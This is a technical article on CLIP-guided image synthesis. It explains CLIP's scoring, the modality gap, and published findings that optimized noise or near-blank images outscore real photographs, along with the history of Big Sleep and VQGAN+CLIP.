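# CLIP-guided image synthesis and what it shows about CLIP's concepts

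## How CLIP scores an image and how the score can be maximized

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that measures how well a text describes an image. OpenAI released it in January 2021. Given a photograph and the caption "a photo of a dog", CLIP returns a number that tends to be higher if the photograph does show a dog. CLIP cannot generate images itself, but within the month programmers and artists were using it to make them. In this practice, called CLIP-guided image synthesis, they started from random noise or the output of an image generator and changed the image step by step to raise the number for a chosen text (the prompt). Some of the results were recognizable and even attractive. Others were noise, or had words where an object should have been. Because the image is changed only to raise the number, the results are evidence about what the number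 measures.

### Two encoders and one training task

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses a version whose image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and relates the patches to one another through 12 layers. The text encoder also has 12 layers, and each encoder outputs 512 numbers. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so that only its direction matters, and compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

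Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP, trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They gathered the pairs with about 500,000 search queries, mostly common words, phrases and names, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. Nobody labelled the images for training, and each caption was text that already accompanied the image online.

The training task is a matching game. In OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that announced the model, the company put it this way: given an image, predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts accompanied it in the dataset. Write xᵢ for the embedding of the i-th image in a batch of N pairs and yᵢ for the embedding of its caption. The quantity that training lowers is then

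loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) ]

together with a mirror-image term, of equal weight, in which each caption has to find its own picture among all the images of the batch. The dot xᵢ·yⱼ is the cosine between image i and caption j. The fraction in square brackets is a softmax, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities that add up to one, and here it gives the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption. The number τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the softmax separates close scores. Training adjusts it along with everything else. It starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01, which amounts to multiplying every cosine by 100, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues had set.

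The formula depends only on differences between cosines and has no term for what a good picture of a caption looks like. If every caption's cosine with an image rose by the same amount, that image's contribution above would not change, so a cosine of 0.27 against rivals at 0.10 does as well as 0.90 against rivals at 0.73. The mirror-image term would change, but it too only compares cosines, this time between one caption and the real images in the same batch. With a scale of 100, a lead of 0.17 over each of 32,767 wrong captions gives the right one a probability of about 99.9 percent, and the loss is then so close to zero that training hardly changes the weights. Any cue that produces such a lead is therefore enough. It may be the shape of a dog, a leash and a lawn, or the written word "dog", a cue that recurs in later work with CLIP.

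OpenAI expected that a model could do this task well across so many captions only by learning to recognize a wide variety of visual concepts and connect them with their names. CLIP largely met this expectation on ordinary images. It classified the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, as well as the established image classifier ResNet-50 did, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 had trained. However, it did little better than chance at counting objects.

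### Reading the score

The CLIP score of an image for a text is the cosine between their embeddings, which some authors multiply by a constant. Hessel and colleagues, who proposed the score for grading captions, set negative values to zero and multiply by 2.5. The cosines they observed ran only from about 0 to about 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to about 0 to 1.

The raw numbers can be misleading because the band is so narrow. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.33 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.27 with "a photo of a dog". The softmax multiplies the difference of 0.06 by 100 before exponentiating, so the odds in favour of the cat are e⁶, or roughly 400 to 1. Even a difference of 0.01 gives odds of 2.7 to 1.

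In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) measured the band of scores for a single caption. They compared ImageNet photographs with captions of the form "a photo of a" followed by the category. The photographs averaged 0.267 and a blank white canvas averaged 0.176, so less than a tenth of a unit separates a picture of the right thing from a picture of nothing. Nearly blank images that they optimized against CLIP reached 0.331, which is 0.064 above the photographs, the same gap as between the cat and the dog in the example.

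The softmax also has a weakness, because its probabilities depend on which captions are offered. OpenAI tested CLIP on photographs of faces with a list of labels that combined racial categories with offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP assigned the offensive terms to about 32.3 percent of the people aged 20 or under. Adding the label "child" lowered the rate to about 8.7 percent, although the model and photographs were the same. A caption can therefore receive a high probability because it fits the image better than the other captions, even if it fits badly.

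The score still works well for grading captions. Hessel and colleagues compared it with experts' ratings of captions for several thousand photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.512. The best earlier automatic measure reached 0.501, but it needed four or five human-written reference captions for each image, while the CLIP score needed none. Another test paired correct captions with copies in which one noun had been replaced by a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" changed to "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2 percent of the time. However, both tests used photographs that people had taken for their own reasons, and none of the images had been made to score well.

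### The modality gap

CLIP embeds photographs and their captions in separate regions of its space, a separation that Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 captioned photographs and found that the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart, on a sphere of radius 1. Each region is also narrow, and the embeddings of two different pictures have an average cosine of 0.47. Gupta and colleagues report cosines of only about 0.27 to 0.34 between photographs and fitting captions, so two unrelated photographs are usually closer to each other than either is to a correct description of itself.

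Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to initialization, since two networks with random weights already put their outputs into two separate cones, and the training loss then fails to bring the cones together. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the loss alone, because a gap still appeared in an experiment that removed the other suspected causes. Mager, Nassar and Hansen make that case more directly in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on two altered views of the same handwritten digits, so there was neither a second modality nor an initial separation. At a low temperature like CLIP's, the two sets of embeddings moved apart as soon as training began. They argue that moving images in general away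 from texts in general shrinks the sum in the loss's denominator, which lowers the loss regardless of content.

It is less clear whether the gap does harm. Liang and colleagues improved some of CLIP's classifications by widening it, while Mager and colleagues improved classification with a modified loss that narrows it. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single effect or remedy that holds for every task.

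Because of the gap between image and text embeddings, no photograph's embedding comes near the embedding of a prompt. Even good matches have a cosine of around 0.3, far below the maximum of 1, so a search that keeps increasing the cosine will eventually move the image's embedding out of the region where photographs lie.

### The general problem

Nearly all the methods of CLIP-guided synthesis are attempts at the same problem. Find the image x that maximizes

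score(x, prompt) + λ · log p(x)

where p(x) stands for how probable x is as an ordinary image, and the weight λ decides how much that should count. The scheme is older than CLIP. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used it with image classifiers and captioning networks, and split each step of the search into a move toward images that look generically real, a move toward images that fit the label, and a little random noise for variety. They pointed out that much earlier work had in effect left out the move toward realism. Such searches produced "fooling" images, unrecognizable to people and classified with high confidence.

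For CLIP there is also a theoretical reason to include the second term. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, set out what the scaled score would equal if training had succeeded completely:

100 · cos(image, text) = log [ p(image | text) / p(image) ] + a constant for each text

The score is the logarithm of p(image | text) / p(image), which compares how probable the image is among pictures with this caption with how probable it is among all pictures. Adding log p(image) to the score leaves log p(image | text), whose maximum is the most probable picture for the caption. That is more or less what a person who types a prompt wants. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals p(text | image) / p(text), so maximizing the score alone finds the image that makes the caption most probable, even if that image is strange or rare. The result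 could therefore be a caricature even if CLIP were flawless.

For images that never occur, p(image) is practically zero with or without the caption, and the training pairs contain nothing from which the real CLIP could learn the ratio. The score it still gives such images is therefore an extrapolation.

### Where the search can act

Because CLIP is differentiable, a computer can calculate how a tiny change in any number that feeds into the image would affect the score, then adjust all those numbers together to raise the score. Some methods instead just try changes and keep the ones that improve the score. The techniques differ in which numbers they adjust.

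The most direct choice is to adjust the pixels themselves. A picture at CLIP's usual input size has 150,528 adjustable values, three for each pixel, and each can change independently of the others. Any preference for realistic images therefore has to be added separately. For example, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, added penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels and on large pixel values. These penalties are crude substitutes for log p(x), because many smooth, pale images are not pictures of anything.

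Instead of adjusting pixels directly, a search can adjust the latent code of an image generator, the internal numbers from which the generator produces a picture. Big Sleep and VQGAN+CLIP, the programs that made CLIP art popular in 2021, worked this way. Every candidate is then an output of the generator, and a generator trained on photographs can produce only a small part of all possible pixel patterns. The generator prior is this limit or, in other methods, a softer pull toward images like those the generator trained on. It serves the same purpose as log p(x) but doesn't require calculating a probability.

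CLIP can also guide diffusion models, as *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes. A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that has been added, in varying amounts, to images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, over many steps, until a clean picture is left. With CLIP guidance, the sampler computes at each step which change to the partly denoised image would raise its CLIP score, then shifts the next image in that direction by an amount the user sets. This moves the image toward the prompt, while the diffusion model pushes it toward realism.

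Finally, the search can change the generator itself. In work that Nichol and colleagues cite, Kim and Ye edited images by continuing to train a diffusion model so that its output would match a text according to CLIP. Because the generator's prior is stored in the weights being changed, too much of this optimization can erode the prior that was supposed to restrain it.

### When the score rises and the picture does not improve

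An adversarial image is one that a model scores highly for a label or text that people would not apply to it. It may be a meaningless pattern, or a normal photograph with changes too small to notice. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) found in *FuseDream* that such images are easy to make for CLIP, and that using a generator does not prevent them. A single standard attack produced a near-copy of a photograph with a much higher score for the chosen text. They then took a generator trained on ImageNet, started from a latent code for a picture of a dog, and maximized the score for "a photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours.

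Liu and colleagues addressed this with augmentation, which means randomly changing the image before CLIP scores it. They shifted and resized the image, altered its colours and blanked out patches, then maximized the average score over many such versions. Tiny changes that fool CLIP at one exact alignment of the pixels tend to fail once the image moves, but a cat is still recognizable. With the averaged score, the search that had been stuck turned the same dog into a white cat. Liu and colleagues argue that augmentation preserves an image's meaning for CLIP because CLIP saw varied views and colourings in training. This is slightly overstated, since Radford and colleagues used only random cropping as augmentation, though the 400 million web images in the training set already vary a good deal.

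The dog that was still a dog after the search shows why it is hard to tell whether the search or CLIP is at fault. Liu and colleagues report that the white cat gained about as much in plain CLIP score as the retouched dog had. So CLIP did give a cat a higher score for the word "cat", and the first search had simply stopped at the nearest change that raised the score. But CLIP scored the retouched dog about as highly, and a better search would not change that.

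Maximizing CLIP's score can produce images unlike any photograph, so it can reveal how CLIP scores images that tests on photographs would miss. It also shows what CLIP associates with a text, even though CLIP cannot draw, and Kazemi and colleagues use it for this purpose. They caution that faults seen when CLIP is used to generate images do not necessarily appear when it sorts or scores existing ones. The resulting image also depends on the starting point, the penalties, the augmentations and the generator, so it does not directly show what CLIP has learned.

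A bad picture with a high score can therefore result from a problem with CLIP's concept, the search, or how someone interprets the score. The concept is at fault if CLIP has tied the text to the wrong features or to too few of them. This fault should persist when the starting point and method change, and it should have some counterpart when CLIP handles real photographs. The search is at fault if a better picture with an equal or higher score existed. The interpretation is at fault if someone treats the score as a measure of picture quality, because CLIP was trained only to compare real images and captions. CLIP's own score can't be used to distinguish these causes, because the search has already raised it. The pictures have to be assessed by a person or a different model that had no part in the optimization.

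## Optimizing pixels directly: noise and near-blank images that outscore photographs

A search that adjusts pixels directly, with no penalty and no generator, can reach any image. When it maximizes the CLIP score for a prompt, it usually produces noise, which CLIP scores higher than photographs of the thing the prompt names.

### Gradient ascent on pixels

The simplest such search is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the score. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran 500 steps from a grey image with a little random noise, with only a loose limit on how far the image could move from grey. With ordinary CLIP models, their text prompts mainly produced more noise.

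A related experiment by Croce and colleagues makes it unlikely that the noise contains a faint likeness that CLIP detects and people miss. For each of 100 photographs, they searched for a new image whose CLIP embedding matched the photograph's, then used several models to compare the new images with the originals. The average cosine was 0.99 with CLIP but 0.07 with DINO, an image encoder trained without text. People saw only noise in these images. DINO does give higher scores to better reconstructions. When the team repeated the search on two CLIP models that they had fine-tuned to resist adversarial changes, people could recognize the results, and the average DINO cosines were 0.43 and 0.49.

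### A white canvas and 50,000 tries

It is hard to be sure by eye that a field of coloured speckle contains nothing. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a white canvas and changing so little of it that it is visibly almost empty. Their method, SPOOK, is a random search that uses no gradients. It picks a random pixel and one of its three colour channels, gives that channel a random value, and computes the new score. It keeps the change permanently if the score rises and undoes it otherwise. It then tries another channel that it has not yet changed, and stops after 50,000 tries.

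They ran the search for the captions of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, using a version of CLIP from OpenCLIP, a collection of openly available models. On average, the search changed about 440 of the canvas's 150,528 channels, or 0.29 percent. These changes raised the mean cosine from 0.176 to 0.331, above the photographs' 0.267. Each accepted change added less than 0.0004 on average, and together the specks do not form a picture of anything.

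The specks are still specific to their caption. When Gupta and colleagues compared each image with all 1,000 captions, the intended caption ranked first for 94.1 percent of the images. They repeated the experiment with Flickr30k, where each photograph has five human-written captions, using the average of the five caption embeddings as the target. The intended target ranked first for 87.6 percent of the images. The optimized images scored 0.351 against 0.340 for the real photographs, a much smaller advantage than before, because real photographs scored higher here than with the short ImageNet captions.

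An image search engine ranks images for a caption rather than captions for an image, so the near-blank images are ranked against every photograph in the collection. Gupta and colleagues added their 1,000 images, one per category, to the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set. For 54.8 percent of the captions, the near-blank image made for that caption ranked first. They then added the same images to the 1.28 million photographs of the training set, where they made up 0.078 percent of the total. The matching near-blank image still ranked first for 32.1 percent of the captions. For almost a third of the captions, then, a white square with specks outscored all of the roughly 1,280 training photographs of the category. The search that produced the near-blank images had not used any of these photographs.

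The same thing happened with BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with clinical text. Starting from black canvases, the search produced near-blank images whose average cosine with the written reports of 500 chest X-rays was 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the X-rays themselves. The near-blank image outscored the real X-ray for 91.2 percent of the reports. With a second collection, which paired X-rays with captions from published articles, the two averages were almost equal. In one example, the team took a canvas that BiomedCLIP had scored above the real X-ray and asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, whether it was a lung X-ray. The model answered that it was a black image with no diagnostic content.

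### What the controls rule out

Gupta and colleagues also changed the starting canvas, the choice of edits, the model that scores the result and the finished image. The table gives the share of images whose intended ImageNet category ranked first among 1,000. Chance would give 0.1 percent.

| Condition | Intended category ranks first |
|---|---|
| White canvas, same CLIP model | 94.1% |
| Same number of edits, made at random | 0.1% |
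| Search starts from a black canvas | 35.3% |
| Search starts from random noise | 0.1% |
| Image scored by a CLIP model with larger patches | 1.1% |
| Image scored by DINOv3, which has no text encoder | 0.6% |
| After JPEG compression at quality 75 | 14.1% |
| After cropping to the central 90 percent | 4.7% |
| After a slight blur | 18.8% |

Random specks lowered the mean cosine to 0.138, below that of the blank canvas, so the increase in score depends on which changes the search keeps.

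Another control tests whether a near-blank image is a very faint sketch of its subject, in which case adding a real photograph of the subject should raise its score. Gupta and colleagues blended each near-blank image into a photograph of the same category in 100 small steps and scored every step. In many cases the score dropped sharply at first and recovered only as the photograph came to dominate. In the example they show, a blend of the near-blank image and a photograph of an Irish water spaniel matched "a photo of a Irish water spaniel" less well than the near-blank image alone. The two images therefore owe their high scores to different features. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that near-blank images lie in isolated pockets of high similarity. The evidence for this is weaker, because they followed only one straight path between each pair of images, and overlaying a photograph on a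 delicate pattern would disturb it anyway.

The CLIP model with larger patches was trained on the same kind of task and also recognizes photographs of spaniels, yet it almost never matched the specks to the right caption. A little of the effect carried over, since the median rank of the intended caption was 176, compared with about 500 by chance. But most of it depends on the details of one network's weights. If the specks showed something that spaniels have in common, a second network that recognizes spaniels should respond to them as well.

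The effect is just as fragile when the image changes. Trimming the edges of a near-blank image and enlarging it again moves every speck relative to CLIP's grid of patches, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after its edges are trimmed. In a test on 64 of the images, the 10 percent crop lowered the mean score from 0.336 to 0.202, most of the way back to the score of a blank canvas. Liu and colleagues used augmentation to exploit this fragility.

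*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) attached a separate readout to each layer of an ordinary image classifier, then altered photographs so that the final layer would assign them to a wrong category. The probability of the wrong category rose only in the last few layers, while readouts from the middle layers still indicated the original object. This suggests that the noise and near-blank images may also produce the target output without the intermediate features that normally lead to it. The experiment did not involve CLIP, but its result fits the finding that the specks work for one network and fail for closely related ones.

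Gupta and colleagues suggest that their edits fail from a noisy start because dense noise drowns out the small signal the edits build up. In the next experiments, however, gradient ascent reaches very high scores from random noise. The failure is therefore better evidence about their weak search method, which changes one channel at a time, than about whether CLIP is vulnerable only when the background is plain.

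### One image for many prompts

A near-blank image matches a single caption. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for one image that would match many captions at once. They chose the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, including the "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica", and searched for the image x that maximizes

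min over k of cos(x, captionₖ)

which is the lowest of its ten scores. Because only the lowest score counts, the search cannot succeed by matching a few titles very well and neglecting the rest.

After 1,000 steps of gradient ascent from a random image, the result looked like noise and had a cosine similarity of about 0.54 with each of the ten titles. The artworks scored 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. A second search started from an existing picture and could change each colour value by at most 15 of 255 levels. Its result still resembled the original, apart from some unnatural patterns, and scored about 0.46 with every title. A third search used no gradients and was limited to images that the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can produce from its latent codes. Its result scored only about 0.33, just enough to match or beat the artworks, and people could not recognize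 anything in it.

Freiberger and colleagues then made a single image to match 25 ImageNet categories at once. It outscored 99.92 percent of the validation photographs in those categories. On average, it also outscored 87.3 percent of the photographs in the other 975 categories, even though the search had not used their names. The team attributes this to many ImageNet categories being close in meaning. To test this, they made images for half the categories in each of four groups (dogs, vegetables, motor vehicles and musical instruments). These images scored nearly as well on the other half of their group.

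Ordinary pictures can serve the same purpose with smaller changes. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, studied models that, like CLIP, embed several kinds of data in one space. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions and altered an image by at most 16 of 255 levels per channel to move its embedding toward that average. One such image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, ahead of 5,000 real photographs. Some unaltered photographs also match captions they don't fit, but the most frequent of these ranked first for only 102 captions. Aiming at the average works because the embeddings of different captions lie fairly close together, so an image near the middle is close to all of them.

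The highest scores come from *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which started from a picture of sunflowers and optimized it for the same ten artwork titles. The optimization maximized the average score while penalizing differences between the ten scores and colour values outside a chosen range. The picture reached an average cosine of nearly 0.66 and, according to the paper, stayed about as clear as the original.

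Chen and colleagues also found that converting their optimized images to greyscale lowered the score by 63.2 percent on average, compared with 8.5 percent for unaltered images. The search had probably put much of its signal into fine differences between the colour channels, which greyscale conversion removes. Chen and colleagues suspect instead that CLIP relies too heavily on colour, but the small drop for unaltered images is evidence against this, at least for ordinary photographs. Freiberger and colleagues found their own images similarly fragile, since blurring any one region lowered the score by 0.1 to 0.2.

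This fragility makes the images fairly easy to detect. Chen and colleagues used the drop in greyscale to separate altered from unaltered images with 91 percent accuracy, though they appear to have tuned the thresholds on the images they tested. Freiberger and colleagues trained a separate network to spot altered pictures, and it was 99 percent accurate. Neither test included images also optimized to evade the detector. Repairing CLIP itself was harder. Freiberger and colleagues trained it further on examples that included noise and optimized images, which they gave a special label for images that are not pictures. The old optimized images then scored poorly, but a new search against the retrained model soon found others that scored about as well as real photographs.

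### Does the modality gap explain it?

Freiberger and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both attribute these images' high scores to the modality gap. The gap separates the embeddings of photographs from those of even fitting captions, so an image unlike any photograph might have an embedding closer to the captions than any photograph's.

Some of the evidence supports this. The altered picture still looked like the original, but the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings was only 0.29. Liang and colleagues found an average of 0.47 between unrelated photographs. If that figure roughly holds for this version of CLIP too, the altered picture's embedding was further from the original's than the embeddings of two unrelated photographs are from each other on average.

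Freiberger and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by moving all image and text embeddings toward each other, which narrows the gap. The noise image that had outscored 99.92 percent of photographs then outscored only 3.2 percent. But the team had optimized that image for the original embeddings, and such images fail after almost any change. A new search against the shifted embeddings is a fairer test, and the best noise image it found still outscored 63.2 percent of photographs, down from 99.92 percent.

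Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, offer indirect support. They closed the gap in several models and found that the models then changed their answers less often when random noise disturbed the embeddings, with no loss of accuracy. They did not test optimized images, which move an embedding in a deliberately chosen direction. Their mathematics also implies that if the gap is at right angles to all the directions in which captions differ from one another, moving every caption along it changes each caption's squared distance from a given image by the same amount. The captions therefore stay in the same order for any image, including a near-blank one. Closing the gap could then change how a near-blank image competes with photographs, but the specks for "Irish water spaniel" would still match that caption better than the other 999.

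The strongest evidence against the modality gap as a full explanation comes from DINOv3, which has no such gap because it learned from images alone and has no text encoder. In place of a caption, Gupta and colleagues used the average embedding of a category's 50 validation photographs as the target. Their search again turned white canvases into near-blank images, and the intended category ranked first among 1,000 for 85.8 percent of them. The search worked on DINOv3 models of three sizes, though its success rate fell from 96.5 percent for the smallest to 72.5 percent for the largest.

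The near-blank images outscored photographs less clearly here than with CLIP, where both their median and their mean were higher. Here their median cosine was higher (0.637 against 0.610), but their mean was lower (0.537 against 0.580). The comparison somewhat favours the photographs, since the target is an average of those same photographs. Even so, the difference from CLIP suggests that the modality gap makes it easier to outscore photographs.

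Image embeddings are hard targets for a search that changes one channel at a time, but much less so for gradient ascent. When Gupta and colleagues used the one-channel search and replaced the ImageNet captions with image embeddings as targets, success fell from 94.1 to 27.8 percent. The gap would lead us to expect this drop, because captions lie outside the region of photographs. But Croce and colleagues also used image embeddings as targets, and their gradient ascent produced noise with a cosine of 0.99 to the embedding of a photograph, a match that does not involve crossing the gap.

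A more general explanation applies to both CLIP and DINO. CLIP reduces the 150,528 values of an image to a few hundred numbers, so an enormous number of different images must have nearly the same embedding. Training determines the embeddings of photographs and other real images, but it hardly constrains those of other images. These make up almost all possible images, and nothing keeps a search over pixels away from them. The modality gap also keeps the scores of real photographs low, which makes them easier to exceed.

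A better search would not solve this problem, although it helped Liu and colleagues turn their dog into a cat. The photographs here score lower than the noise, so a more thorough search would only move further away from them. The specks show that a high CLIP score is no evidence that an image is a picture at all, so any method that maximizes the score needs another way to ensure that it produces one. They don't show that CLIP's concept of a spaniel is wrong, because they have no effect on a closely related model and stop working after a slight crop.

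## Steering early image generators with CLIP: Big Sleep and VQGAN+CLIP

In 2021, programmers and artists made recognizable pictures using the same CLIP score that yields noise when a search adjusts pixels directly. Their programs used an image generator to produce every candidate picture, and CLIP scored many random crops of each picture instead of scoring it once as a whole. The results still had many faults, but because people combined CLIP with several generators, one can often tell whether a fault came from CLIP, the generator or the search.

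### From Deep Daze to VQGAN+CLIP

OpenAI released CLIP on 5 January 2021. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a history of the scene written later that year, people worked out within a day that CLIP could steer existing image generators. The most prominent of them were Ryan Murdock, who posted on Twitter as @advadnoun, and the artist Mario Klingemann. One of Murdock's early programs, which became known as Deep Daze, combined CLIP with SIREN, a network that computes a picture from coordinates. Big Sleep followed, using BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. Its name alludes to a film noir and to DeepDream, a 2015 technique that altered pictures to strongly activate chosen neurons in an image classifier.

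Big Sleep probably appeared within two weeks of CLIP. Another programmer soon turned it into a command-line tool, which the open-source code catalogue Ecosyste.ms dates to 18 January in its entry *big-sleep*.

Sources disagree about who first combined CLIP with VQGAN, the generator behind much of the CLIP art from that spring onward. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) credits Katherine Crowson with originating the idea, while *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*, a biography from the artists' residency Stochastic Labs, credits Murdock. Crowson and colleagues acknowledge that Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it, and say that Murdock declined an invitation to be a co-author. They also cite two of Murdock's Twitter posts, one of which mentions work on using CLIP with VQGAN. The timestamps encoded in the posts' ID numbers date them to 4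 and 6 March 2021. Crowson's version became public in April.

Murdock was posting about combining VQGAN with CLIP roughly a month before Crowson's release, but Crowson's version was the one that spread. This doesn't establish who had the idea first. The credit for the earlier method, which combined BigGAN with CLIP, is clearer, because a comment at the top of one version of Crowson's program attributes the original combination to Murdock.

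### How VQGAN+CLIP makes a picture

Patrick Esser and colleagues at Heidelberg University introduced VQGAN in December 2020. Its encoder compresses a picture into a grid of vectors, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from the grid. Before decoding, VQGAN replaces each vector in the grid with the nearest entry in its codebook, a list of vectors learned in training. Liu and Chilton (2021), in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used a version trained on ImageNet, with 16,384 codebook entries and one grid vector for each square of 16 by 16 pixels.

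The grid of vectors is the latent code that the search adjusts. The procedure of Crowson and colleagues runs as follows:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding. This happens only once.
2. VQGAN's encoder turns an image of random pixel values into the starting latent code, z. To edit an existing picture, the user starts from that picture instead.
3. The program replaces each vector in z with the nearest codebook entry, and the decoder turns the result into a picture.
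4. The program takes many random crops of the picture. It flips, tilts and recolours them at random, adds noise, and resizes each one to the 224 by 224 pixels that CLIP accepts.
5. CLIP embeds every crop, and the program computes a loss from the embeddings.
6. The program calculates how each number in z affects the loss and changes all of them slightly to lower it. It then returns to step 3 and draws new crops.

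With K crops, the loss is

loss(z) = (1/K) Σₖ θₖ² + α · (mean of the squared numbers in z)

where θₖ is the angle between the embedding of crop k and the embedding of the prompt. The angle shrinks as the cosine rises, so lowering the first term raises the CLIP score. It never gets close to zero, because even a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. The second term keeps the numbers in z small, with a weight α that declines during the run. Crowson and colleagues added it because their pictures often contained patches of unwanted texture.

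In step 3, a tiny change in z usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get around this, the program passes the gradient back as if no replacement had taken place. The weights of CLIP and VQGAN never change, so the method needs no training. Crowson and colleagues ran 400 rounds per picture, which took about three minutes on a fast graphics card and more than fifteen on an old one.

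### What the crops do

The original Big Sleep program averaged CLIP's score over 128 crops of each image. When Colton, Smith and colleagues adapted it in *Generative Search Engines* (2021), they tried scoring only the whole image, which would have been simpler and faster. This did not work, even though BigGAN was still producing every candidate. They could use fewer than 128 crops, but they still needed some.

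Crowson and colleagues explain that the gradient from a single image is very noisy and that averaging over altered copies reduces the noise. Part of this noise probably comes from patterns like the specks in the near-blank images, which lost most of their effect after a slight crop. When the crops fall in different places, such a pattern helps in only a few of them, and the small changes it makes to the latent code mostly cancel. A dog's face stays recognizable in every crop that contains it, so the changes it makes add up.

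Sloan (2021), in *The cutouts*, used the same prompt, settings and random seed to generate pictures with 30, 20, 10 and 2 crops per round. The pictures became fuzzier and more general as the number of crops fell, though Sloan did not find the 30-crop pictures clearly better than the 10-crop ones. Sloan believes the program draws new crops in every round. If so, even a 10-crop run would use 4,000 different views over 400 rounds, which would make the small difference less surprising.

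Using crops can also lead the search to spread the subject over the canvas, because the program compares every crop with the whole prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a sheep on a hillside", and a crop scores 0.30 if it contains a sheep and 0.18 if it contains only grass. A picture with one sheep, visible in half the crops, averages 0.24. A picture with bits of sheep everywhere might score 0.28 in every crop, so its average is higher, even though none of its crops reaches 0.30.

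Crowson and colleagues note that a crop may cut out an important object, but report that this caused no trouble in practice. However, when they compared augmentations, they found that randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the crops reduced "clutter and unwanted duplicative generations", so duplicates did occur. They illustrate the comparison with only one prompt, "a child's drawing of a cathedral", so it is weak evidence that the remedy works.

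The size of the crops should affect how strongly they encourage repetition. In Big Sleep, the average crop was 80 percent as wide as the picture, so most crops contained whatever was near the middle. Many later programs used a wider range of crop sizes. Klingemann, whom Sloan quotes, explains that this lets the search work on the whole image and its details at once, but the small crops then fill in the details with more of the subject. The placement of the crops also gives the centre more influence on the loss, because a crop half as wide as the picture always includes the centre line and hardly ever includes the outermost edge. This favours a composition with one focus in the middle and neglected edges.

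### The generators and their faults

SIREN provides the weakest prior of the generators that Murdock used. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour, and the search adjusts its weights until CLIP scores the resulting picture highly. It starts with no training on photographs. Its only bias comes from being built from sine waves, which makes some patterns easier to produce than others. Any resemblance to a real scene in a Deep Daze picture must therefore come from CLIP and the crops.

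BigGAN has a much stronger prior. It learned to produce photographs in the 1,000 ImageNet categories from two inputs, a random vector and a vector that specifies the category. Big Sleep adjusts both, and it can produce things absent from BigGAN's training data because the category vector can become a mixture of categories. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, asked it for "a giraffe in the Great British Bakeoff", though ImageNet has no giraffe category. The image showed heaps of giraffe-spotted dough about two stories high and a muffin-shaped object with a tall spotted neck.

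The categories the generator was trained on also affect the pictures. Colton and colleagues report that a random starting point usually gives a dog or a bird, and that many finished pictures still looked like one. They had the program try 20 random starts and keep the one closest to the prompt and furthest from the words "dog" and "bird". Shane's "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" gained increasingly fine texture but kept looking like a dog. Similarly, a dog stayed a dog when Liu and colleagues searched for a cat, but Shane's program was already using crops.

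Big Sleep's most dramatic failure was sudden collapse. Shane watched "Spiderman delivering pizza" go from something like a colourful emu to chaos, then to a rudimentary Spider-Man with a slice, and finally to a white canvas, from which it never recovered. Other prompts ended in neon stripes or pastel smears. Shane attributes these collapses to the search wandering into extreme values. The documentation of *Big Sleep* also warns that the program "often steers off the manifold into noise", away from the latent codes for which BigGAN produces realistic pictures. The program has an option to save the highest-scoring picture of a run and another to limit the number of categories in the mixture, which makes the search more stable but less inventive.

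A collapse probably has a different cause from the noise that pixel optimization produces, although the two look alike. Colton and colleagues report that the score usually levels off during a search and sometimes drops sharply below zero. If those drops are the same collapses, CLIP scored the collapsed images very low, and the search failed because it took too large a step and could not recover. In pixel optimization, by contrast, CLIP scores the noise higher than photographs.

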